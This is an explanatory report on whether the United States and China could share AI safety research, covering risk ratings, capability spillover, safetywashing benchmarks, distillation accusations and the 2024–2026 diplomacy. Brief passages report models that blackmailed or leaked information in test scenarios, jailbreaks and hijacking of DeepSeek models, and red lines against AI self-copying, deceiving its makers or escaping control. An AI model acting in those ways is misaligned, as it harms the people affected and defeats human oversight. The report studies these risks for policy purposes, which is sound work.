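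In their view, existing safeguards leave a gap. An American academic who wants to work with a Chinese laboratory typically has to look into its military links, compare names with sanctions lists and check whether the subject falls under export controls. These checks cover the partner and the broad subject, but they don't help anyone decide whether a method for detecting faked test results is safer to share than a method for making a model follow instructions.

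### Four risks and four areas

Joint safety research could advance the frontier of AI capabilities, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or give a dishonest partner an opening for sabotage. A safety technique can advance the frontier just by making a model reliable enough for new uses. If neither country had the technique before, the gap between them might not change. Sharing a technique that only the Americans had would narrow the gap without advancing the frontier. A dishonest partner could also misuse shared computers or plant flaws in shared software.

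Bucknall and colleagues rate the areas as follows:

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
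| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

The ratings are the preliminary judgments of 22 authors and are not based on measurements. Some of the authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so they have an interest in finding topics that look safe. The authors also did not assess the benefits of working together in each area, so a low rating means that a topic is fairly harmless but doesn't show that cooperating on it is worthwhile.

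Verification research is well suited to sharing because it confirms or refutes a claim someone has already made. Inspectors who only checked a company's statement that it had trained a model on a particular dataset would learn whether the statement was true, but they would learn something new about the model if they worked out the training data from scratch. Two governments can agree in advance which statements to check, much as the members of the Open Skies Treaty agreed which sensors their aircraft could carry and how much detail the pictures could show.

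Shared protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a method for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They mostly record what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's systems to write one. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that protocols are not purely academic research, and of their four areas, protocols are the safest but involve the least research.

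#### What the low ratings assume

Bucknall and colleagues concede several exceptions. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification, and it could reveal properties of the system that its developers did not know about. This risk is remote for now because existing methods cannot handle language models. A more immediate problem is that designing a device to monitor AI chips might require detailed knowledge of the chips. An inspector who visits a data centre to count its hardware may also notice how the owner protects it.

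Protocols have problems too, because states and companies sometimes use standards bodies to favour their own industries. World Trade Organization rules push countries to use international standards instead of national ones. Bucknall and colleagues write that this gives Chinese actors cover to impose on foreign companies in China certain telecommunications standards that those actors had largely pushed through themselves. Bucknall and colleagues regard such abuse as exceptional. A joint standard for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could also reveal weaknesses in the systems that companies already use.

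A bigger weakness is that the ratings treat the areas inconsistently. The low risk ratings for verification and protocols assume that partners will avoid the sensitive parts, while the ratings for evaluations include them. Bucknall and colleagues say that partners could avoid the sensitive parts of evaluations too, for instance by testing whether a model produces biased statements and not whether it can break into computers. A joint study of why test scores are unreliable would probably expose less than a jointly designed monitoring chip, even though the study falls under evaluations and the chip under verification. The four risks are more useful as questions about a particular project than as a way to rank whole fields.

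Infrastructure, meaning shared software and computers, gets the worst ratings because people can use it for almost anything. A computing cluster for safety experiments could also train a dangerous model. Bucknall and colleagues think a rival would struggle to hide this on shared machines, and that joint software would add little to the tools already available to anyone. Testing software is easy to share. Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's program, runs whatever tests its user supplies, so two governments could improve a program like it together without showing each other their tests.

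### How safety work makes models more capable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of capability spillover. A language model writes several answers to the same request, and people choose the ones they prefer. The developer trains a second model on these choices to predict which answers people will like, then adjusts the language model over many rounds to write answers that the second model scores highly.

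RLHF rewards the answers people prefer, which are correct, clear and useful as well as polite and harmless, so a government that taught a rival the method could not limit its use to harmlessness. The method also works for any set of values. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a developer could use it to encourage respect for freedom and equality or to instil Chinese Communist Party ideology.

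Safety research can also advance capabilities indirectly. Researchers study how models work internally, a field called mechanistic interpretability, largely to gain evidence that the models are safe. According to RAND, discoveries in this field have in a few cases inspired designs that make models more efficient. These designs help developers who are short of computing power, including Chinese ones who cannot buy the best American chips, but they do not improve safety.

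#### Measuring the overlap

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how far safety tests are tests of general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests, such as mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They then combined each model's results into one capability score, a weighted sum with the weights chosen to make the models differ most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' test results.

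Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, scoring every test so that a higher score meant a safer model. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and −100% would mean they were reversed. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the researchers treated any correlation under 40% as low.

| What the safety test rewards | Test | Correlation with capability |
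|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Resisting prompts that get round a model's refusals ("jailbreaks") | Three attack methods | −28% to −43% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
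| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests closely tracked capability. A company could use those tests to present a larger model as a safer one, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

These figures show that more capable models do better on certain safety tests. They don't measure spillover, which is how much a piece of safety research would improve a model's general ability. But if a safety score rises with general ability, a joint team could raise it by making the model better at everything, and the rival would gain those improvements too. A low or negative correlation makes that less likely. By this measure, research on flattery or jailbreak resistance is a better candidate for sharing than research on making answers more accurate, although a team that studied jailbreaks together would also learn how to attack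 the other side's products.

Newer models are much more capable than those in Ren's study. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar check on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, using tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether each is safe or unsafe. Accuracy averaged across safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. A correlation of 1 would mean that both tests ranked the models identically. Accuracy on the safe records alone had a correlation of only 0.16. The same test can therefore look like a measure of capability or of something separate, depending on which score a researcher reports.

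Small samples can mislead too. When Wang and colleagues had tried only nine models, the 0.16 figure was 0.85. Ren's figures may also be misleading, since they come from only 26 models.

Wang and colleagues also found a fault in R-Judge's main score, which rewards a program for answering "unsafe" every time. If a share p of the records is unsafe, that program scores 2p / (1 + p). In R-Judge p is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69 and beats five of the 21 models tested. Rivals could work together on faults of this kind, because finding and fixing them takes no secret knowledge and does not improve any model.

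Some newer evidence suggests that certain safety problems are separate from ability. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak information, Wang and colleagues found that the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a study of 37 kinds of model behaviour, reports that the developers of a test called MASK found no correlation between honesty and general capability. This is compatible with the high figure for TruthfulQA, because knowing more helps a model make true statements but does not necessarily lead it to state what it believes.

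### Tests for biological and cyber danger

To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers need to know which steps amateurs usually fail at. They write questions about those steps and compare the model's answers with the correct ones. The test and its answers are therefore a partial guide to the obstacles and how to overcome them. If government specialists write the test, their choice of questions may also reveal what they have learned from secret work.

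Cyber tests pose a different problem because a developer could use them to train a model to attack real networks. Testers often give the model a simulated network to attack and a program that reports whether the attack succeeded. A developer could run the same simulation thousands of times and reward the model for each success. RAND cites this kind of reuse as a reason for caution. Bucknall and colleagues add that even a reliable scale for measuring a dangerous ability would help someone who wanted to build it, by showing them whether they were making progress.

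Testers also try to get a model's best performance, or they might underestimate the danger. Their methods can also improve models outside testing. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and Bucknall and colleagues report that developers now include the phrase in the standing instructions of some reasoning models.

In Ren's figures, scores for lacking weapons knowledge fell steeply as models became more capable, so a developer could hardly use these tests to pass off a stronger model as a safer one. That makes WMDP a good safety measure by Ren's standard, but a more detailed test of the same danger would be among the worst things to share with a rival. Two governments therefore can't decide what to work on from a correlation with capability alone.

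Engineers have built early versions of secure testing environments that might help. These hide the tester's questions from the model's owner, who sees only that a test took place and perhaps the score. But both sides would have to trust the computers running the test, so they would still need a way to verify them.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union designs for a nuclear safety device called a permissive action link, a lock that opens only with the right code. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined this kind of sharing in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), and Bucknall and colleagues draw on his work.

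They say the disclosure was possible because both governments recognised that they would gain from preventing an accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough for Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

A third reason, according to RAND, is that American and Soviet specialists already had a history of dealing with each other. The lack of such a history hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances favoured it. This is an argument for starting contacts on AI safety before a crisis makes them necessary, though there are few cases and the countries differed in other ways. American officials also feared that better control over its weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness, which could increase the danger overall.

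Established cooperation can also lapse. The United States and China jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, or NTI (2026), an American non-profit. Experts from the two countries met at the centre in July 2026 for an unofficial dialogue.

The comparison with AI fails mainly because a lock controls who can set off a bomb without making the bomb more powerful, and its inventors could describe it separately from the bomb. RLHF, by contrast, changes the whole model and usually makes it more useful. Some AI safety tools are closer to a lock, such as a separate program that watches what an agent does and stops it when it breaks a rule. Bucknall and colleagues think that joint work on evaluating such monitors would not carry the same risks as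 joint testing of the models themselves.

The American government controlled its nuclear weapons and could decide for itself to describe the locks on them, but private companies hold much of the knowledge about frontier models. A government that wanted to share a technique might first have to persuade a company to disclose it.

The objection about Pakistan also applies to AI. Armies are more likely to use an AI system if it is reliable and easy to control. RAND warns that safer AI could make China a stronger competitor, or that China could give slightly safer but still unreliable systems military roles in which a failure could start a crisis. It therefore suggests that the United States stick to non-technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting. The United States might learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's regulations on AI systems required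 in some form by early 2025.

RAND admits that its objection also applies to some of the non-technical subjects. Taken to its conclusion, the objection would count against almost any safety improvement a rival might gain, including those that would keep a failing Chinese system from harming Americans. It is a good reason not to help with military systems, but a weaker reason to avoid research on the safety of civilian models that people in both countries use.

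### What already crosses the border

An accord would leak knowledge only if a rival could not easily get it elsewhere, and much of AI research is already open. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though Americans write most of their safety papers without foreign partners. Companies have also moved knowledge in both directions. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia published deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI research worldwide.

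Some developers also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, is one of them. Researchers can study these models without asking the other government. Ren and colleagues, most of whom worked at American institutions, included a model from Alibaba's Qwen family in their study. Wang and colleagues tested three Qwen models and two from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, through ordinary online access.

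#### The distillation accusations

Companies can also copy abilities from closed models. In distillation, a developer sends many requests to another company's model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The new model can acquire some of the original's skills even though the developer never sees the original's weights or training data. Anyone with enough accounts and money can try this, whether or not the two governments do research together.

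On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of this kind. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba among them, and reports that the agencies thought the campaigns probably took place with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation "groundless". Neither statement shows how much any of the firms gained, which would depend on how many answers they collected and how much of their models' ability came from other training.

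If the Americans are right, Chinese firms already have a cheaper and more direct way to copy American abilities, so an accord on, say, incident reporting would help them copy very little more. But the same firms would have a motive to abuse any access an accord gave them. Joint testing of closed models would be the most obvious way to do so, because testing a model and distilling it both involve sending requests and recording answers. A test such as R-Judge needs only a few hundred requests, while distillation usually needs far more, so the two governments could reduce the danger by capping the number.

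Another argument for sharing is that China's skilled researchers will eventually discover most American techniques themselves. RAND replies that a lead of even a few months could be valuable, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster. This is a fair reason to protect techniques that make models more capable, but a much weaker reason to protect a method of finding faults in test scores, which gives nobody a lead.

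An accord could add to what rivals already share. Existing databases of AI incidents rely on news reports, and Bucknall and colleagues argue that data on undisclosed incidents may be crucial for estimating risks. Two agencies could exchange such data. Joint work could also produce verification tools that both sides trust because they built them together, which neither could achieve by publishing its own tool.

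### A meter for training runs

One project worth trying is a method for checking how much computing power a training run used. The two governments would need such a method if they ever agreed to report or limit the largest runs, but they could develop it without agreeing to any limit. Bucknall and colleagues note that these methods are at an early stage.

Ren and colleagues estimated the computing behind a model with a simple formula:

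operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. An inspector would have to get the parameter and token counts from the developer, and many developers keep them secret. Ren and colleagues could estimate the number of operations for only 21 of the 26 models they studied.

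The inspector could instead start from the hardware. Suppose a chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second but manages 40% of that in practice. The run would then take 2,000 chips about 87 days. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and days would have to allow for chips working at full speed, which gives a maximum of 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, two and a half times the true figure. A closer estimate requires knowing what fraction of full speed the chips reached, and that would tell a competitor how efficiently the developer's engineers use them.

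The risk of advancing the frontier is small, because counting operations doesn't improve a model. A very detailed meter might help engineers see when their chips were idle and so train more cheaply, but leading developers can already measure idle time themselves.

The project could help a rival catch up if it revealed a company's training recipe, including the model's size and the amount of text, but the researchers would not need a real recipe. They could train a small model of a published design on published text, so everyone knew the right answer in advance, and see which measurement method came closest. Then they could try to fool their own meter, for example by hiding part of a run or splitting it between two buildings. American and Soviet scientists compared their instruments similarly in the Joint Verification Experiment.

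How much the work would expose other secrets depends on where the meter is placed. Building one inside the chip would require knowledge of the chip's design, which the American side would be unlikely to share. A meter that measured the electricity supply or the traffic between machines would require much less of that knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues cite proposals for mechanisms that don't depend on the chip's specifications. The team could also use older chips in its own laboratory, away from any company's data centre.

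Sabotage is the most serious of the four risks for this project, because a partner could plant a flaw that let it make the meter read low at will. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. Each country could also build its own meters from agreed drawings, as the Apollo–Soyuz engineers did with their docking gear, and compare readings from the same run. Cheats could study an open design too, so the meter would have to work even against someone who knew every detail of it.

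The research itself would therefore give away little. Most of the risk would come later, if governments put the meters into commercial data centres and sent inspectors to read them. The meters could not find undeclared data centres, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest other checks, such as spot inspections of chip shipments. Even an accurate reading would leave out some of the computing behind a distilled model's ability, which another company had paid for.

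## What have the United States and China tried on AI safety so far?

American and Chinese scientists write papers on AI safety together and have met to agree on what the dangers are. Experts from both countries have also worked on international reviews of the evidence. Their governments held one round of talks in 2024, let them lapse, and started again in 2026. Of these efforts, only the papers are joint research. No accord between the governments supports that research, and American officials say the science agreement renewed in 2024 excludes AI.

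| Contact | Who takes part | Joint research between the two countries? |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authored papers | Scientists at universities and companies | Yes |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior scientists, unofficially | No, joint statements |
| Singapore Consensus | Researchers from universities, companies and safety institutes | No, a list of research worth doing |
| International AI Safety Report and UN scientific panel | Independent experts | No, reviews of existing research |
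| Joint testing by national AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the European Union at its founding | No, China was not a founding member |
| Government talks | Diplomats in 2024, trade negotiators in 2026 | No |

### Papers without an accord

In 2017, China became the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, but Americans write most of those papers without foreign partners. Fewer than half therefore have a Chinese co-author, and probably far fewer, because some of the foreign co-authors come from other countries.

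Counts like this usually classify authors by where they work, not by nationality. A Chinese student at Berkeley counts as American, so the figures miss a lot of everyday contact. They also don't measure how closely co-authors worked together.

US and Chinese researchers don't need a treaty to write a paper together, which helps explain why joint papers continued when relations were bad. But they can study only what they can get, mainly published tests and models that anyone can download. They usually can't see a company's unreleased model or a government's file of AI accidents. They also depend on universities and funders that may become wary of supporting joint work, as the fall in US–China papers across the sciences after 2019 suggests.

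### What scientists have proposed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house in England. Regular participants include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing.

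At Ditchley the scientists urged leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, or deceiving its makers. In Venice that September they turned to enforcement, calling for governments to prepare for AI emergencies, developers to show that powerful models were safe, and states to fund independent research on verification. A fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with AI systems that might escape human control.

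The group's proposals became more practical over time. A red line against self-copying is of little use unless someone can tell when a model has crossed it, so after the Beijing meeting the group naturally turned to verification. But its statements are not binding, and the two governments have announced no joint fund for this research.

Scientists at such meetings can affect policy only if someone carries their ideas to officials, as Pugwash participants did. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue may have contributed to that agreement, but officials could easily have reached the same position on their own. Such effects are hard to confirm, and historians needed Soviet archives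 to trace even part of Pugwash's influence.

#### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 researchers met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on which safety problems most needed work. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from American universities, and from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Experts from the American and Chinese AI safety institutes also took part. The meeting produced the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which is closer to a research agenda than any of the dialogues' statements.

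It sorts the work into three areas. Assessment covers ways to measure what a model can do and how much harm it might cause. Development covers building models that reliably do what their makers intend. Control covers what happens after release, including how to monitor a model and stop it when it misbehaves. The participants treated these as layers, so that if one failed, another might still prevent harm.

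They also looked for research that competitors could share without much risk to themselves, and compared this to how rival aircraft makers share safety information. Their examples included verification and standards for managing risk. Bucknall and colleagues reached a similar view later that year, though not fully independently, because some of the same scientists took part in both efforts.

The Singapore Consensus didn't assign any of the problems to anyone or set a budget. It also had no equivalent of the joint commission to which the American and Soviet working groups of 1972 could send their proposals for approval.

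### Shared reviews of the evidence

The United States and China both signed a declaration on AI risk at a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain then commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. The first full edition, in January 2025, had 96 expert contributors and an advisory panel nominated by the United Nations, the European Union, the OECD and 30 countries, including China.

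The contributors review published studies and describe where experts disagree. They don't run experiments or recommend policies. Their review helps a government learn whether scientists elsewhere share its own scientists' worries, and it fits Haas's account of how experts form a common view. But the two governments did not have to accept the findings, and the Trump administration declined to back the second edition in February 2026.

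The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and are to summarise the evidence each year for a UN meeting on AI governance. When the Assembly voted to appoint them in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. The panel includes both American and Chinese experts, so they can write a report together, though without the US government's support.

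### Joint testing without China

National AI safety institutes test models together. In November 2024 the United States convened the first meeting of an international network of institutes, whose other founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union.

In their first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 to see whether different teams would get the same results. They found that small differences in method could change the scores. Anyone could download the model, so no company had to open its systems to a foreign government. The study was modest, but a US–China accord might support joint research of this sort.

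China was not among the founders and had no AI safety institute at the time. In February 2025, a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and state research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. Because the association is a network rather than a single agency with its own testing staff, an American official who wanted to repeat the Llama exercise with China would first have to find out which member could make commitments on behalf of the others.

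In September 2025 the American agency published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models, which it could test without Beijing's help because the models were open. The agency found them weaker than the best American models and easier to hijack with malicious instructions. The Chinese developers had no part in choosing the tests, and a rival government's evaluation of their products is unlikely to persuade anyone in Beijing.

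### From Geneva to Beijing

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. On 14 May 2024, White House and State Department officials met a delegation led by China's foreign ministry in Geneva. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their industry. The two governments held no second round under Biden.

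The next step came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. It was a real agreement on a subject China had been reluctant to discuss, but neither side took on any work as a result, and they set up no way to check each other's compliance.

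By the time Donald Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, Anthropic had released a model called Mythos to a limited group, and its abilities in cyber operations had alarmed officials in both capitals. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes the Chinese reaction in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, published by DigiChina, a forum run from Stanford University. She says officials at first suspected American hype or a pretext for shutting China out, then began to fear that American firms would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure stayed exposed to them.

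Lee thought this gave Beijing a real incentive to support a protocol of "best practices" on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. She also expected China to keep pushing its companies to deploy AI agents quickly, because it sees them as a chance to leap ahead.

The summit produced a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, but no AI protocol. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the forum, wrote that the summit had highlighted the need for "a real U.S.–China dialogue" on frontier AI. He also wanted Washington to consider steps beyond dialogue, such as letting China use powerful American models for defensive purposes like protecting critical infrastructure.

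That would be a much larger step than joint testing. A model that helps engineers find and fix weaknesses in a power grid can also help an attacker find them. Triolo argues that a country with undefended networks also endangers others. American officials who already accuse Chinese firms of copying American models would probably not accept this argument.

### The dialogue of September 2026

The dialogue began as an item in a trade negotiation. In September, Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI at an eighth round of economic talks in New York. The two men led the AI discussion, according to CCTV's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesman called it the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations. The talks in Geneva two years earlier had involved different officials,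 who worked on foreign policy and security.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue, with another round in November, and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The foreign ministry said the purpose of the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI".

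The White House described much the same package but called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and said the two sides had agreed to the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Chinese officials continued to say AI. The disagreement over the name is minor, but two governments that cannot use the same word for the technology will find it hard to write the shared definitions that safety researchers want.

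Neither government's description mentions research, a budget or a working group. The agreement therefore provides for less than the 1979 science agreement, which set out how agencies could sign agreements for their own projects.

#### Is this as far as it can go?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. VOA reported his reasoning that the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so both governments are wary of any cooperation that might affect the race. He still sees some use in the dialogue, because it could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

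Kyle Chan of Brookings makes a more hopeful point about the same race. He told AFP, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him "more leeway" to approve the discussions. The two views are compatible, and together they suggest that the talks depend on the state of the competition. A Chinese model that clearly beat the American ones would strengthen the argument for talking about safety, but it might also make the White House less willing to support the talks.

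Others argue for starting small. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the "low-hanging fruit" was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Melanie Sisson of Brookings did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later work.

The 1972 agreements partly support Sisson, since they led to some good projects. But they came with joint bodies that had to meet and approve the work, and without such a body a modest agreement may not grow into anything larger.

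### "Best practices" for testing

Bessent went further than the September texts in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations on 10 November. He said the two sides expected to share "best practices" for testing advanced models before companies release them, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said the exchange would cover ways to keep human judgment in command of the technology.

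This statement is the closest either government has come to proposing work on technical AI safety, but he was describing an expectation and announced no programme. Some coverage made it sound firmer. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) summarises the speech as saying that a new dialogue in Shenzhen "will share testing methods".

The value of the exchange would depend on what the two sides do with it. Officials could hand over guidelines they have already published, which would be easy but teach little. It would be more useful for specialists to meet and explain how they test, including what has gone wrong, much like the week that American and Soviet computer experts spent in Washington in 1972. The exchange would become joint research only if the two sides ran the same tests, compared the results and tried to explain the differences,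 as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did with Llama.

"Testing before release" also means different things in the two countries. Chinese rules require companies to assess public chatbots and similar services before launch, and much of that assessment covers what the services produce, including politically forbidden content. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the federal testing agency examine models before release, with more attention to dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A first meeting could explain these differences. But American officials would not want to help improve Chinese tests for political obedience, so they would have to decide which Chinese practices to leave out of any cooperation.

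### New chip controls, then a summit

Six days after the speech, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. Earlier rules limited sales to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on the same chips in data centres abroad. The new measures are meant to stop that (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day, Beijing threatened countermeasures.

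The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the chip rule, according to *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report published by Mint. Bessent's department was therefore behind both the safety dialogue and the new controls. He saw no contradiction, arguing that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

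Beijing may see the chip controls as proof that Washington wants safety talks on its own terms while holding China back in AI itself. Chinese officials said something like this in Geneva in 2024. But when Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies, the Chinese account of the meeting called for closer coordination on AI risks without mentioning chips.

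Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that the omission was unsurprising, because Beijing wanted to stress the broad direction of relations. If he is right, the omission is weak evidence of whether China would protect the AI talks in a real dispute over chips. China's threatened countermeasures would be a better test.

The controls could also directly hinder joint research. A Chinese team that could not rent advanced American chips would have to run its half of an experiment on Chinese hardware, older chips, or whatever the United States would license. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy with a licence was the H200, and Bessent said on 20 November that there were few Chinese orders for it. Researchers could use such equipment for small experiments, such as comparing ways to measure a training run, but testing the largest models would be harder.

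#### The military understanding

Bessent also told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. As he described it, that agreement is far broader than the 2024 nuclear statement from Lima. But the Lima wording appears in both governments' accounts, while the Shenzhen understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

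Chinese official reports used vaguer language. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". That wording would cover civilian AI as well as weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. The two governments would first have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much a human must do.

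Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there were still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. He also worried that commanders under pressure would come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone had defined which decisions must stay with humans. American and Chinese specialists could study both problems together using invented cases, without discussing real weapons or plans.

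Trump's remarks make it hard to know how much he wants from the Chinese on AI. According to Mint, Fox News reported him as saying that both leaders wanted regulation. In Shenzhen he also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. A joint research accord would fit that second remark better than a treaty would, because it would not impose any regulation.

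### The November round and the Miami summit

The round of AI talks promised in September was separate from the leaders' hour in Shenzhen. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), an article in a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had confirmed the talks for 27 November. Their teams had been settling the agenda and the list of participants online and in person, as part of the trade consultations. Many American officials are on holiday that day, the day after Thanksgiving, so the date needs better confirmation than one newspaper report.

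It is unclear whether the round took place. Other talks that month were better documented publicly. A farm trade group held its first meeting in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced it the day after it ended, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The two militaries discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and encounters at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

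Those subjects have standing groups of officials who meet whether or not their presidents do. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that the two sides might prefer to begin with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought summits were valuable when they built institutions that could settle disputes without the presidents. The AI dialogue was furthest from this standard. Even an established channel can move slowly. Differing views within the American government helped delay the militaries' planned memorandum on preventing accidents.

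Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, Sky News Arabia (2026) reported. Their more urgent business was a trade truce that would expire on 10 January 2027 and a dispute over whether China was supplying American firms with the rare earth metals it had promised. In late November, three parts of the US government also warned companies that new Chinese regulations might lead to limits on managers and staff entering or leaving China. Any American laboratory would have to consider that warning before sending researchers there.

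The AI talks could suffer if the truce fails, because Bessent and He run them alongside the trade negotiations. This arrangement gave the talks two leaders with direct access to their presidents, which the Geneva talks never had. It also made the AI talks easy to suspend in a dispute over tariffs or metals, much as Washington let the Soviet science agreement lapse over Poland.

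## What separates a useful accord from a symbolic one?

The AI dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to hold could lead to joint research, or it could remain a regular meeting where officials state their positions. An agreement's wording is a poor guide to which will happen. The US–China science agreement kept much of its general language through years of busy cooperation and years when hardly anyone seemed to use it. Six tests that apply to any science accord are a better guide.

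| Test | What counts as passing | An earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Each government sets aside funds for the accord, so its projects don't compete with agencies' ordinary work | The 1972 science and environment agreements failed, because Congress voted nothing for them |
| Named projects | Each project has a goal, a date and a responsible person on both sides | Apollo–Soyuz passed |
| Joint outputs | The partners produce something neither would have produced alone | The earthquake records from Tajikistan passed |
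| Access | Scientists reach people and places that the other side normally keeps closed | The seismic stations in Kazakhstan passed |
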